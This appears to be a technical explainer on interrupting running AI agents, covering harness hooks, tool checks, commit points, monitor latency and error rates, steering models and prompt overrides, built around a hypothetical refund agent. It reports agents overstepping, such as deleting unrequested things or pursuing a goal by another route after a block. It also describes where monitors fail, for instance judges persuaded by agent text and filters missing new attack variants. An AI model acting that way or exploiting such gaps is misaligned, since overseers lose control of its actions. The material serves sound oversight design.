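# Intervening in a running AI agent: prompt overrides, activation steering, tool revocation and pausing under time limits

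## How an agent runs and where it can be interrupted

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or something stops it. An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's bad paragraph because an agent can send e-mails, delete files or move money. It often does so dozens of actions into a task that nobody is watching closely, and some of those actions cannot be undone.

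An intervention is an outside change to a run in progress, meant to alter what the agent does next. An operator may make it by pressing a Stop button, but agents work so fast that a second program often makes it instead. Interventions range from adding one sentence to the text the model reads to killing the process. How well an intervention works depends a good deal on when it is made.

In a hypothetical case, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. In one run, the agent makes 40 tool calls, one every three seconds, to look up orders, check delivery records, issue refunds and write to customers. Call 23 is a refund to the wrong customer, and the payment becomes final 400 milliseconds after the agent sends the call. This agent is slow, at 20 calls a minute. Errico (2026) allows for hundreds a minute in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for controls on what agents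 do.

### One pass through the loop

The model can only write text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as controlling, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the run's state is kept and when the run may stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent in enough detail to follow one pass through its loop.

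The harness first assembles the context: the instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the history of the run so far. It sends this to the model's server, which converts the text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model then generates new tokens one at a time. For each token, it computes long rows of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and uses them to choose the next token. The finished tokens form either a closing message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. In the refund run, the call would name the refund tool and specify an account and an amount.

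The dispatcher, the part of the harness that carries out calls, then runs the tool or passes the request to an outside service, which acts on it or fails to. The harness appends whatever comes back to the context and queries the model again with the longer text. Anthropic, whose developer toolkit runs the same kind of loop, calls one such pass a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the closing reply, so a limit of "ten turns" can mean ten passes through the loop or ten full exchanges with the user, each of which may include many passes.

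Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The model's text can change something in the world only through ordinary software, which can block the request, and most of what follows depends on this.

A reply can contain several tool calls. Anthropic's toolkit can run read-only calls in parallel, but it runs calls that change something one at a time. Joshi describes a common shortcut in which the harness starts a read-only call as soon as its parameters are complete, before the model has finished writing, because waiting would add seconds to every read. Writes, and any calls that need approval, wait until the reply is finished. If someone cuts a reply off halfway, a lookup may therefore have already run, but a refund should not have, provided the harness has classified the refund tool correctly.

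A tool call also has an output and an effect, and Errico insists on distinguishing them. The output is the value returned to the context, such as "success" or a row of order data. The effect is the change outside the agent, such as money in another account or a message in somebody's inbox. The model receives only the output. Errico sorts effects into those that someone can reverse, those that nobody can, and those that set off further changes in connected systems.

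### Six places to act

The context is the easiest place to intervene. The harness sends it again with each request, so whoever controls the harness can add a message between requests. In Codex, for example, when a user changes the agent's permissions mid-conversation, the harness appends a message under the "developer" role, which ranks above user messages and below system messages, and leaves the earlier text unchanged. The new message has no effect until the next request, and even then the model may not follow it.

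An outsider can also alter the activations while the model is generating, even in the middle of a sentence, before it has produced a tool call. Few operators can do this because, as Bolin notes, inference usually sits behind an interface that takes in text and returns text. An operator that rents a model through such an interface cannot change its activations, although the company that runs the model can.

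Each request also includes the list of tools. If the operator removes the refund tool from the list, the next request no longer offers it, but a call already sent is unaffected. Changing the list also means more computation, because the server normally reuses its work on the unchanged part of the context, and Bolin names a changed tool list as one of the things that prevent this.

The dispatcher is the last point inside the harness before a tool call takes effect outside it. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach hooks there, which are functions that run before a tool call and can block or rewrite it. Hooks run in the application and take up no room in the context, so they do not rely on the model's cooperation. When a hook blocks a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not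 proceed, so the agent may still pursue the same goal after a call is blocked.

An operator can also interrupt an agent from outside the harness, by revoking its credentials. Every call to an outside service runs under some identity, in which Errico distinguishes the human the agent acts for, the service account or key, the particular agent session, and the privileges attached to each at that moment. Revoking the shop's key at the payment provider does not depend on the harness working correctly, which matters if one accepts Errico's premise that an attacker may have compromised the model and the software around it. However, any other program that uses the same key also stops working.

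Finally, someone can end the process. This stops the loop but does not recall requests the agent has already sent. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls in agent frameworks, notes that cancelling a LangGraph run stops its worker, but a tool call may already have started.

None of the six places to interrupt an agent is simply the best. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing safeguards by the stage at which they act, from before the model plans anything to after the action has taken effect, and finds the same trade-off throughout. Earlier safeguards can prevent damage but have to rely on text and intentions, while later ones can use evidence of what the agent actually did, though possibly too late to prevent the damage.

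### What counts as an intervention

An intervention can be divided into four parts: the evidence that triggers it, the decision someone makes on that evidence, the means of carrying out the decision, and the state it leaves the run in. For call 23, the evidence might be an account number that does not match the order. The decision is to refuse the call, the dispatcher carries out the refusal, and the run continues with the refusal in its context and 17 calls left.

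Each piece can go wrong while the others are fine. If the mismatch arose only because the customer changed banks, the refusal is a false alarm. The decision may be right but come late. People tend to forget the end state. If an operator stops the agent after it issues a refund but before it enters the refund in the shop's books, the payment is left unexplained, and the next agent to look at the order may well refund it again.

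Monitoring provides evidence about a run but does not change it. *Steering*, from the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes separate components for monitoring and intervention. A context provider records each tool call with its inputs, times and result, and a handler reads that record and decides whether to intervene. The context provider alone would log the shop's wrong refund without stopping it.

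Rules fixed before the run are not interventions either. If the shop never gives its agent a refund tool, or caps every run at 50 calls, those limits don't depend on anything that happens during the run. The distinction is a little less clear for checks that act during the run. A check written months ago is an intervention if it refuses a call today because of what the agent did two minutes earlier. A check that refuses file deletion in every run, whatever has happened, is a fixed rule. Strands Agents uses "intervention" for both.

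Retraining changes the model's weights, and with them every later run. For the run in question it comes far too late.

### Five possible decisions

The same toolkit gives a convenient picture of what a decision can be. In Strands Agents' *Interventions* a handler returns one of five answers, and the framework works out the consequences. Applied to a pending tool call, they look like this:

| Decision | The pending call | The run | Call 23 |
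|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Runs as written | Continues | The wrong customer gets the money |
| Deny | Does not run | Continues; the model reads the reason | No refund, though the agent may try another route |
| Guide | Does not run | The model gets feedback and tries again | After a hint to compare account and order, a correct refund may follow |
| Confirm | Waits | Pauses until a person answers | A clerk looks at the name and the amount |
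| Transform | Runs in altered form | Continues | The handler substitutes the account on the order |

Deny and guide both cancel the call and send text to the model. A deny skips all remaining handlers, whereas after a guide the framework lets all handlers run and merges their feedback into a single message. When handlers return different actions, the order of precedence from highest to lowest is deny, confirm, guide, transform and proceed.

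Handlers can act before the run begins, before and after each query to the model, and before and after each tool call, but not every answer is available at each point. Confirm works only before a tool call. Guide also works after a model reply, where it discards the reply and asks for another. The framework doesn't limit how often this can happen, so a handler that rejects every reply will keep the agent rewriting until the developer's own code counts the attempts and stops it. Deny after a tool call only produces a warning, because the call has already run.

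A developer also has to choose what happens when the handler crashes. By default, the error ends the whole invocation. The alternatives are to treat the crash as a proceed or as a deny. Treating it as a proceed is sensible for a logger but a poor choice for a refund check, because money would go out unchecked whenever the checking service is down.

Errico proposes a similar set: allow, deny, modify, step-up (ask a person) and defer. Defer, which suspends a call until more information arrives from a person or any other source, has no exact match in Strands. Errico has no equivalent of guide, which fits the difference in outlook. Advice can help a model that is trying to do the job and has made a mistake, but it is of little use in the case Errico assumes, where an attacker may be steering the model.

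All five Strands decisions operate inside the harness. None of them changes an activation, revokes a key, or affects a call that has already been sent.

### When it is too late

The payment commits 400 milliseconds after call 23 leaves the harness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, defines the commit point as the moment after which the tool cannot revoke the effect on its own, such as when a mail system accepts an e-mail for delivery or a request captures a payment. Handing a request to a gate and any computation before that point do not count as execution. Khan tests the stop controls of agent frameworks with dummy tools that write a log entry at the commit point, so each test shows whether the effect occurred after the stop.

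A check in the dispatcher prevents the refund if it refuses the call before time zero. A Stop button that takes effect at 300 milliseconds halts the agent, but the payment provider already has the request, and only the provider can drop it. Revoking the key at 300 milliseconds blocks this call only if the provider checks keys again before it pays, not just on arrival. A stop at 500 milliseconds is 100 milliseconds too late to prevent the refund, but it still spares the shop the remaining 17 calls, which may be worth a lot. *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the usual reason such effects can't literally be undone, which is that the agent does not own them. The only remedy is compensation through a new action, such as asking the customer to pay the money back.

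Chen and colleagues use an earlier point, treating an external effect as committed when the runtime dispatches it, because the runtime can no longer roll it back by itself. By that definition, call 23 is committed at time zero. The two definitions differ by the 400 milliseconds in which the call is in flight, and whether it can still be stopped in that time depends on the service receiving it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside tools, servers should stop work on a cancelled request. They may ignore the notice if the work is complete or the request cannot be cancelled, and the notice may arrive after processing has finished. Khan's definition is better for judging what happened, but Chen and colleagues' is safer for planning unless the payment provider documents a cancellation that works.

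If the first sign of trouble is the outgoing call itself, the intervention window (the time from first evidence to commit point) is 400 milliseconds, and the reaction time has to fit within it. What the model writes about the refund does not change that deadline. The model may not mention the refund in advance, or it may name the right customer while the call contains somebody else's account number, an error that a reviewer who reads only the text will miss. The model can report that the refund has gone through only after the output has returned and it has generated another reply. The payment has long since committed by then, so an operator who hits Stop on reading the report will be too late to prevent the refund. An agent can also announce a disastrous refund and do no harm if the dispatcher refuses the call.

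If the stop comes at 300 milliseconds, nobody at the shop can tell whether it came before or after the commit point. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, distinguish what happened in the world from what the agent's software has observed. If the connection drops at the moment of the stop, the refund may or may not have gone through, and the harness can only record the outcome as unknown. Sending the refund again may pay the customer twice, while reversing it without checking may charge someone who never received it. Databases in a shared transaction run a recovery protocol to resolve this uncertainty. A third-party tool runs none, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers some way to resolve it, such as a status query. The shop should therefore ask the payment provider whether the refund exists before a person or agent tries to repair it.

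## How much time there is to intervene, and how sure one can be

The reaction time runs from the first evidence of a problem until the intervention takes effect. It has four parts, which together have to fit within the intervention window:

detecting + deciding + delivering + taking effect < intervention window

Suppose the shop in the hypothetical refund case runs a monitor on its log of outgoing calls. The entry for call 23 reaches the monitor after 50 milliseconds, and a rule then takes 10 milliseconds to compare the account with the order. The cancellation takes 80 milliseconds to reach the payment provider, which drops the payment 100 milliseconds later. The total is 240 milliseconds, well within the 400-millisecond window. If a language model that needs two seconds replaces the rule, the total is 2.23 seconds, about 1.8 seconds after the payment becomes final.

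Delivering a decision to the agent can by itself use up the time available to intervene. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that inspects tool calls before they run and refers risky ones to a person. The agent's software checks for an answer every two seconds, so even an instant click takes about a second on average to arrive. That is more than twice the refund's window. The delay does no harm in AEGIS because the call waits for the answer.

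The window can also be longer than 400 milliseconds. If the agent opened the wrong customer's record at call 20, the first evidence came nine seconds before the refund, which is enough time for even the slow model. But earlier evidence is usually weaker. An agent that opens the wrong record may well notice and open the right one, so a shop that halts a run at every such slip will halt many good runs.

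### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check must approve an action before the harness executes it. This delays the commit point by however long the check takes, so even a slow check finishes in time to stop the action. However, every call has to wait, including the 39 harmless ones. A parallel check runs while the agent continues, so it adds no delay, but it can't prevent any action that commits before the check finishes.

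If the model that needs two seconds to judge a call works in parallel, its verdict on call 23 arrives 1.6 seconds after the refund becomes final. That is still a second before call 24, so the shop loses one refund. The same parallel check may be useless for an agent that makes 300 calls a minute, or one every 200 milliseconds, because the agent will have sent nine or ten more calls by the time the verdict arrives.

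According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default, so the model may already have run tools when a check triggers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends using the toolkit's blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running checks in parallel when low latency matters more than some wasted work.

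Neither setting would help with call 23, because these checks cover only the user's initial input, and the wrong account number appears 22 calls later. For that, the toolkit has tool guardrails, which run before every call to the tool they are attached to. OpenAI advises developers to put the validation next to the tool that has the side effect. But tool guardrails don't cover the built-in tools for shell commands, computer control and code patches, which are some of the tools a careful developer would most want to check.

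Human approval is the slowest blocking check. In OpenAI's toolkit, a call that needs approval pauses the run, and the application can save the paused run and resume it later, so the decision can wait overnight. Someone has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. AEGIS stops waiting after five minutes, and for cybersecurity work OpenAI advises refusing the action when a review times out. The facts can also change during a long wait. A clerk may approve a refund in the morning for an order that a colleague refunded by hand the evening before.

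At the other extreme, a check can come after the run has finished. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a model that reads their tool use and reasoning. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief, the system reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion and alerts a team to suspicious ones. This is too late to stop any action in the run under review, though it may keep the next run from doing the same thing.

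### What the waiting adds up to

The hypothetical refund run makes 40 calls, three seconds apart, and lasts two minutes. The table adds four kinds of check to this run, using the 8.3 milliseconds that Yuan and colleagues measured for AEGIS and the two-second model judge described above.

| Check | Added to the run | If it recognises call 23 as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule on every call, blocking | 0.33 seconds | The refund does not leave |
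| Model judge on every call, blocking | 80 seconds | The refund does not leave |
| Quick rule on every call, which passes 5% of calls to the judge, blocking | About 4.3 seconds | The refund does not leave |
| Model judge on every call, parallel | Nothing | The refund commits 1.6 seconds before the verdict |

An extra 80 seconds lengthens a two-minute run to more than three minutes. The mixed arrangement adds 0.33 seconds for the rule and, on average, four seconds for the two calls that go to the judge. About one run in eight sends no calls to the judge, while a run that happens to send six waits more than 12 seconds.

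The judge never checks the other 95% of calls, so it can't catch problems the quick rule misses, however good the judge is. The shop could also save time by judging only the calls that change something. If ten of the 40 calls are refunds and e-mails, judging those ten takes 20 seconds, and the shop doesn't need a quick rule to select them.

### How often a check is wrong

AEGIS is quick because it doesn't use a language model to make decisions. It intercepts the model's response, holds the tool call and sends the call's name and parameters to the gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the parameters, down to 32 levels of nesting, so that an attacker can't hide a command deep inside a structure. It checks the text against 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands inserted into a query or the names of files that hold passwords. Then it applies the developer's policies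 and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on 48 attacks they had built from documented techniques, and it blocked all of them. It also stopped six of 500 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took 23.1 milliseconds or less. A gateway in another data centre would add network delay.

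The delay figures are believable, because pattern matching takes little compute and the measurement is simple. The perfect score is much weaker evidence, because the patterns and the attacks come from the same well-known techniques, so the test mostly shows that the software does what its developers meant it to do. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, which they aren't, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. It would very likely also miss call 23, since a refund to the wrong account looks exactly like a refund to the right one.

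The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Six false alarms in 500 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%, and the rate could be quite different for other kinds of work. For example, one of the patterns matches personal data such as e-mail addresses, which a refund agent handles all day.

A rate of 1.2% sounds small, but it applies to each call. If each harmless call triggers a false alarm with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* calls is

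1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 1.2% and *n* at 40, this comes to 38% of good refund runs that would receive an unnecessary intervention. Given the range above, the share could be between 15% and 65%.

The false alarms probably aren't independent. All six in AEGIS came from legitimate database queries that contained an OR condition, which resembles a common attack. An agent that writes such queries will set off the alarm repeatedly, so the false alarms may be concentrated in a few runs, even though the average is still about half a false alarm per run. If each affected run had five, fewer than one run in ten would have any. These errors are annoying but easy to fix. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the particular tool from the rule, which stays in force everywhere else.

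The rarer harmful calls are, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is harmful and that the check catches 95% of those. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are harmful and the check stops 95 of them. It also stops 1.2% of the 99,900 harmless calls, or about 1,200, so only 7% of its roughly 1,300 alarms are correct. Even if the check caught every harmful call, more than nine in ten alarms would still be false, because nearly all of them come from harmless calls. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

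Whether 7% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the run, the operator loses about 13 good runs for every bad one it stops. If it only sends the call to a better judge, 7% is rather good, because about one in 14 of the calls that judge reviews is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all calls.

### A quick filter and a second opinion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage blocking check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check takes the place of a person who approves each command. A model first answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and can then clear the action. The server can reuse nearly all its work from the first reading because only the last instruction differs.

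On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%. Over 40 independent harmless calls, 97% of runs would have at least one false alarm with the filter alone, compared with 15% with both steps. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 90 of the filter's alarms would be correct, compared with one in six after the reasoning step.

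Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted, for example by deleting things nobody had asked it to delete. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and adding the reasoning step raised that to 17%. The reasoning step reviews only the cases the filter flags, so the combined check can't miss fewer than the filter does. It threw out about 95% of the false alarms but also about a ninth of the correct ones. With only 52 cases, the combined check's true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

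In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. More reasoning gives the model more opportunity to find something that looks like consent.

A false alarm in this system usually causes only one retry, because the agent reads the refusal and looks for another way. The system can therefore tolerate a higher rate of false alarms per call than a check that ends the run each time it is triggered. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the run stops and a person takes over, or the process ends if no one is available.

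OpenAI divides the work differently in its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the coding agent works. The boundary serves as the quick filter, so no model is needed to select which actions to review more closely.

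### Training a model to choose its moment

These checks look for bad actions, but an agent can also waste a run through actions that are each fine. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, call this goal drift, where a temporary subgoal replaces the task as the agent's focus. In one of their examples, an agent finds the actress it needs in its first search and then runs three more searches on the same film. They trained a second model, the steering agent, to follow a run, judge when to step in and write the advice.

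After each step, the steering agent reads the question and the history so far. Its fast path is a prompt which asks whether the next action will strongly influence the final result. The model doesn't write out an answer. The software reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token and turns them into a score between 0 and 1, the steering priority:

*v* = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

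Shen and colleagues write this as a logistic function of the difference between the two log-probabilities, which comes to the same thing.

The priority score *v* is then compared with a threshold *τ*. The threshold is soft, so the score sets only the chance of an intervention. The odds of intervening are the odds of *v* divided by the odds of *τ*. A score of 0.8, for example, has odds of 4 to 1. The chance of intervening is then one half if the threshold is also 0.8, and 31% if the threshold is 0.9, which has odds of 9 to 1. An operator can make the steering agent more or less active by changing *τ*, without retraining the agent.

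A soft threshold is fine when the aim is better answers on average, but it is poorly suited to checking an action such as a refund, because a call that scored 0.9 against a threshold of 0.8 would still pass unexamined 31% of the time. Anyone using this design as a safety check would want a hard cut-off.

If the fast path triggers, the slow path begins. The same model reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, which the agent sees only for its next action. Unlike the reasoning step in Claude Code, the slow path has no option to do nothing. According to its prompt, the decision to intervene has already been made, so every mistaken trigger produces a note.

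Both paths read the same context, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The fast path finishes within 0.3 seconds, while the slow path writes about 1,800 tokens and takes 30 seconds. The supervised agent waits during this time. Shen and colleagues measured these times with 12 simultaneous requests per graphics processor, and they would differ on other hardware.

### How the training works

Shen and colleagues use the same experiments to teach the fast path where an intervention matters and the slow path what to write. They take a state from the middle of an earlier run, have the steering agent write four different notes there, and let the run continue twice from each note and twice without any. The search agent stays unchanged. The reward is the word overlap between its final answer and the correct one, or zero if any step breaks the required format.

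If the continuations score 0.4 on average without a note, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the four notes, the state's measured priority is 0.2, the average absolute difference from 0.4. A ranking loss then compares pairs of states from the same task and pushes up the fast-path score of the state with the higher measured priority.

The slow path uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same point. The four results and the unassisted 0.4 form one group, with an average of 0.48. The notes that led to 0.8 and 0.6 beat this average, so training makes them more likely. The harmful note and the one that changed nothing fall below it, so they become less likely.

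A state has high priority whenever interventions there make a difference, for better or worse. A "yes" from the fast path therefore means that the moment is important, but not necessarily that something has gone wrong. Some of the measured priority must also be luck, because each note gets only two continuations. If the agent sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong, the results will differ widely between notes even if the notes are useless.

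### What steering gained

Shen and colleagues tested the steering agent on seven sets of search questions. Without help, the searching agent scored 42.70 points out of 100. An untrained steering agent raised the score by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66. The trained one intervened an average of 0.93 times per task, and runs took slightly fewer steps than without help. The same model, trained with the same method, raised the score by roughly three points when it could only write a plan at the start and roughly two when it could only review the finished answer. This suggests that the middle of a run is a good time to intervene, at least for search tasks like these.

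At the highest frequency of intervention, the gain rose to 17.11 points. The steering agent is a newer and stronger model than the agent it supervises, and it is prompted to write notes that name the exact search to run. If it writes such notes at every opportunity, it may in effect be doing the task itself. The strength of the underlying model can't be the whole explanation, because the same model achieved little without training. But the training consisted of search questions, so the model may have learned to search as well as to supervise.

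The skill carried over to other agents, though all the tests were search tasks. Without further training, it improved three agents from other model families by 5.92 to 15.78 points. It also raised scores on two harder benchmarks that use live web search, from 26.46 to 36.32 and from 16.75 to 23.79, while average accuracy on a third stayed at 49.50.

The harder test used a team made up of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. The steering agent saw only what one member handed to the next, and it could pass the work on, attach a note or send it back. When Shen and colleagues set the untrained version to intervene in about a quarter of the team's steps, the score fell by 1.04 points. When they forced it to intervene at every handoff, the score fell by 7.14 points and the number of steps rose from 9.2 to 24.1, which suggests that it kept sending work back. The trained version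 raised the score by 3.90 and 5.34 points in the same two settings. It still lowered scores on two of the seven question sets, both with simple questions that need only one lookup, perhaps because those runs had little to correct.

The results without training are a reason for caution about putting an off-the-shelf model in charge of a team of agents, because a plausible intervention can be worse than none.

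The timings don't suit the refund agent either. The single-agent test averaged 0.93 interventions in 6.2 steps, or one in about 15% of steps. At that rate, a 40-call run would have six interventions, and the steering agent would add 192 seconds to a 120-second run. No action in these search tasks could commit, so the results show how well agents work but not how reliably anyone can stop them.

### Reading a live stream

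A monitor that reads a run as it happens has to keep up with it. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built software that lets several processes of one model run at once and read each other's unfinished work. They used it to monitor system logs. One process quickly checks whether each new piece of log, at most one second or 1,024 characters long, needs further reasoning. Another reasons about the pieces that do while the log keeps arriving.

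The test had 34 tasks, in which the monitor had to recognise problems such as a memory leak. With the larger of the two models reported for this test, the live monitor was right in 19 tasks (55.9%) and answered after 55% of the log events on average. The same model was right in 21 tasks (61.8%) when it read the entire log first. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. A monitor that had no background process and skipped any log lines that looked unimportant clearly did badly, solving only nine tasks.

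Too much reasoning was as dangerous as too little. Until Yakushev and colleagues told the larger model to ignore unrelated issues and keep its reasoning short, it fell behind the log and its accuracy dropped below 10%. In a parallel monitor, reasoning for a long time about one event delays detection of all later ones. The monitor only reported what it found and did not intervene. Yakushev and colleagues warn that when agents do several things at once, a harmful action may take effect before a slower monitor can intervene.

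### Is a faster check a worse one?

A faster check is sometimes, but not always, less reliable. Claude Code's one-token filter stopped about 20 times as many harmless actions as the full check, but it missed fewer harmful ones because Anthropic had told it to be cautious. Which of the two is more reliable depends on which error is worse. The quick filter alone might be the better choice before an irreversible payment, provided that a refusal does little harm.

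Extra time helps when the check uses it to get evidence relevant to the decision, and more text isn't always such evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the record before the judge reads it, partly so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving. When Anthropic tried leaving them in, the judge performed worse on the cases of excessive initiative.

Human approval, the slowest check, can be less reliable than an automatic one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the coding agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after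 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than developers who are. I would not be surprised if the figure were much higher among those developers, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

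For call 23, the best check is probably a rule that compares the account in the refund call with the customer's account on file with the order. This needs one database lookup, takes milliseconds and catches this error every time, as long as the order is right. A model that reads the conversation takes two seconds and may be misled by an agent that has unknowingly picked the wrong customer. The rule will also stop refunds to customers who have changed banks, but these false alarms are predictable, and the shop can send them to a clerk.

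This works because the mistake is visible in the call's parameters and the harness has a record to compare them with. Claude Code similarly allows file reads and text searches without any check, because those tools can't change anything. This rule adds no delay, and a judge couldn't improve on it.

However, a fast rule can be wrong if it checks the wording of an action but not what the action can do. The OR pattern in AEGIS, for example, can block a harmless query that contains the same words as an attack. Other rules allow too much. Many Claude Code users have rules that permit any command starting with a programming language such as Python, which lets an agent do almost anything. Anthropic suspends these rules while the automatic check is on. The harness also can't look up whether "clean up my branches" covers branches on the shared server. Someone or something has to judge what the user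 meant.

### How long people will wait

Whether 80 seconds of checking is too long depends on who is waiting. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, along with 20 case studies. Of the 53 people who answered the question about delay, 66% accepted response times of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. The agents often did background work that had taken people far longer. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the agents could run without anyone waiting for the reply, and some teams processed requests in hourly or nightly batches.

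For systems like these, the usual argument against blocking checks is weak. A nightly batch of refunds can have a judge check every payment without anyone noticing the delay. But the survey asked about total response time, and a team that accepts a five-minute wait may already be using most of that time. The survey also ran from late July to late October 2025 and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so its percentages describe that group's practice at the time better than they describe practice today.

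Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A check with a false-alarm rate of 1.2% per call interrupts 11% of good runs over ten calls and 38% over 40 calls. A mediocre check is therefore tolerable on short runs, but it will interrupt more good runs as people let agents run for longer.

Five of the 20 case studies needed answers in real time, including voice agents. Two seconds of silence before every action would be hard to justify in a spoken conversation. If the shop wanted to give refunds by telephone, it could keep the account comparison as a blocking check on the refund tool and run a slower judge on the rest of the call in parallel.

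## Changing what the agent reads: prompt overrides

A prompt override adds or replaces text in the agent's context during a run. Operators can use it to redirect the agent, not just stop it, but it only works if the model acts on the new text.

Users of coding agents often make overrides. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, includes a user who asked the agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

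### Four ways to add text

| Override | When the model first reads it | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| New system or user message | At the harness's next request | Calls the model has not yet written |
| Correction appended to a tool result | At the request that delivers the result | The calls after the one that returned |
| Text inserted into the reasoning | As it generates the next token | The call it is still reasoning about |
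| Forced end to reasoning | As it generates the next token | How much more it reasons before it answers or calls a tool |

Suppose the shop in the refund example notices at call 20 that the agent has opened the wrong customer's record. If the harness appends a correction to the result of call 20, the model reads it before writing call 21, which leaves two calls to find the right record before the refund. A separate message would arrive just as early if the harness included it in the same request. But if the model is already writing its next reply, a new message must wait until the model finishes, unless the harness cancels that reply.

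None of the four can take back call 23 once the harness has sent it, because the payment provider doesn't read the agent's context. The model can only write another call to cancel the refund, and this agent is too slow to do that before the payment becomes final.

A model may also ignore an operator's correction if it arrives in a tool result. Web pages, e-mails and other outside text enter the context the same way, and attackers hide instructions in them, so the model may have learned to ignore instructions it finds there. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, found 26% compliance with instructions at the tool level, against 55% elsewhere. The paper is a single-author preprint that tested older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

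Adding text also leaves the old text in place. If the original request names one account and the correction names another, the model reads both and has to infer which one applies. Replacing the old text avoids the contradiction, but the server then has to reprocess everything after the change.

### Interrupting the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone cuts into this text. A model *M* normally turns a question *q* into reasoning *r* and an answer *a*. The experiment splits this into two stages:

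*M*(*q*) → *r*ₓ

*M*(*q*, *r*ₓ, *i*) → (*r*′, *a*′)

Here *r*ₓ is the reasoning up to point *X*, which falls between 10% and 90% of the full length, and *i* is the inserted text. The model then continues with new reasoning *r*′, if it is still allowed to reason, and gives a new answer *a*′. Wu and colleagues measured how often *a*′ was correct at each *X* and how much text the model produced after the interruption.

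A hard interrupt ends the model's reasoning and makes it answer. Accuracy mostly rose with *X*, so unfinished reasoning still helped. But on harder problems, models interrupted early often kept reasoning inside their answers, which could be up to ten times as long as usual. Forcing the model straight into the required answer format made mathematics answers shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on programming tasks, because the models kept reasoning in their code comments.

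A hard interrupt also leaves the agent running. It makes the model finish sooner, possibly with a tool call. If someone forced the reasoning to end before call 23, the refund might go out earlier and with less checking.

A soft interrupt is a request to hurry that lets the model continue reasoning. It did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on hard ones fell by up to 30%. This was largely because the model sometimes abandoned its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". When the request came 90% of the way through the reasoning, some models wrote more than they would have without it.

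The most relevant test for an agent that has made a mistake is the update, which changes a fact in the problem. In one programming task, a jury first awards scores from 0 to *y*, and the update corrects the range to 1 to *y*. Each update was needed to get the right answer. Performance fell by up to 60%, with the largest losses when the update came late. The main cause was that the model compared the update with the original problem, treated the update as unreliable and carried on as before, even though its system prompt had told it to expect updates. With updates at the 30% point, this accounted for roughly 80% of the errors, although one of the three main models, GPT-OSS, rarely did it.

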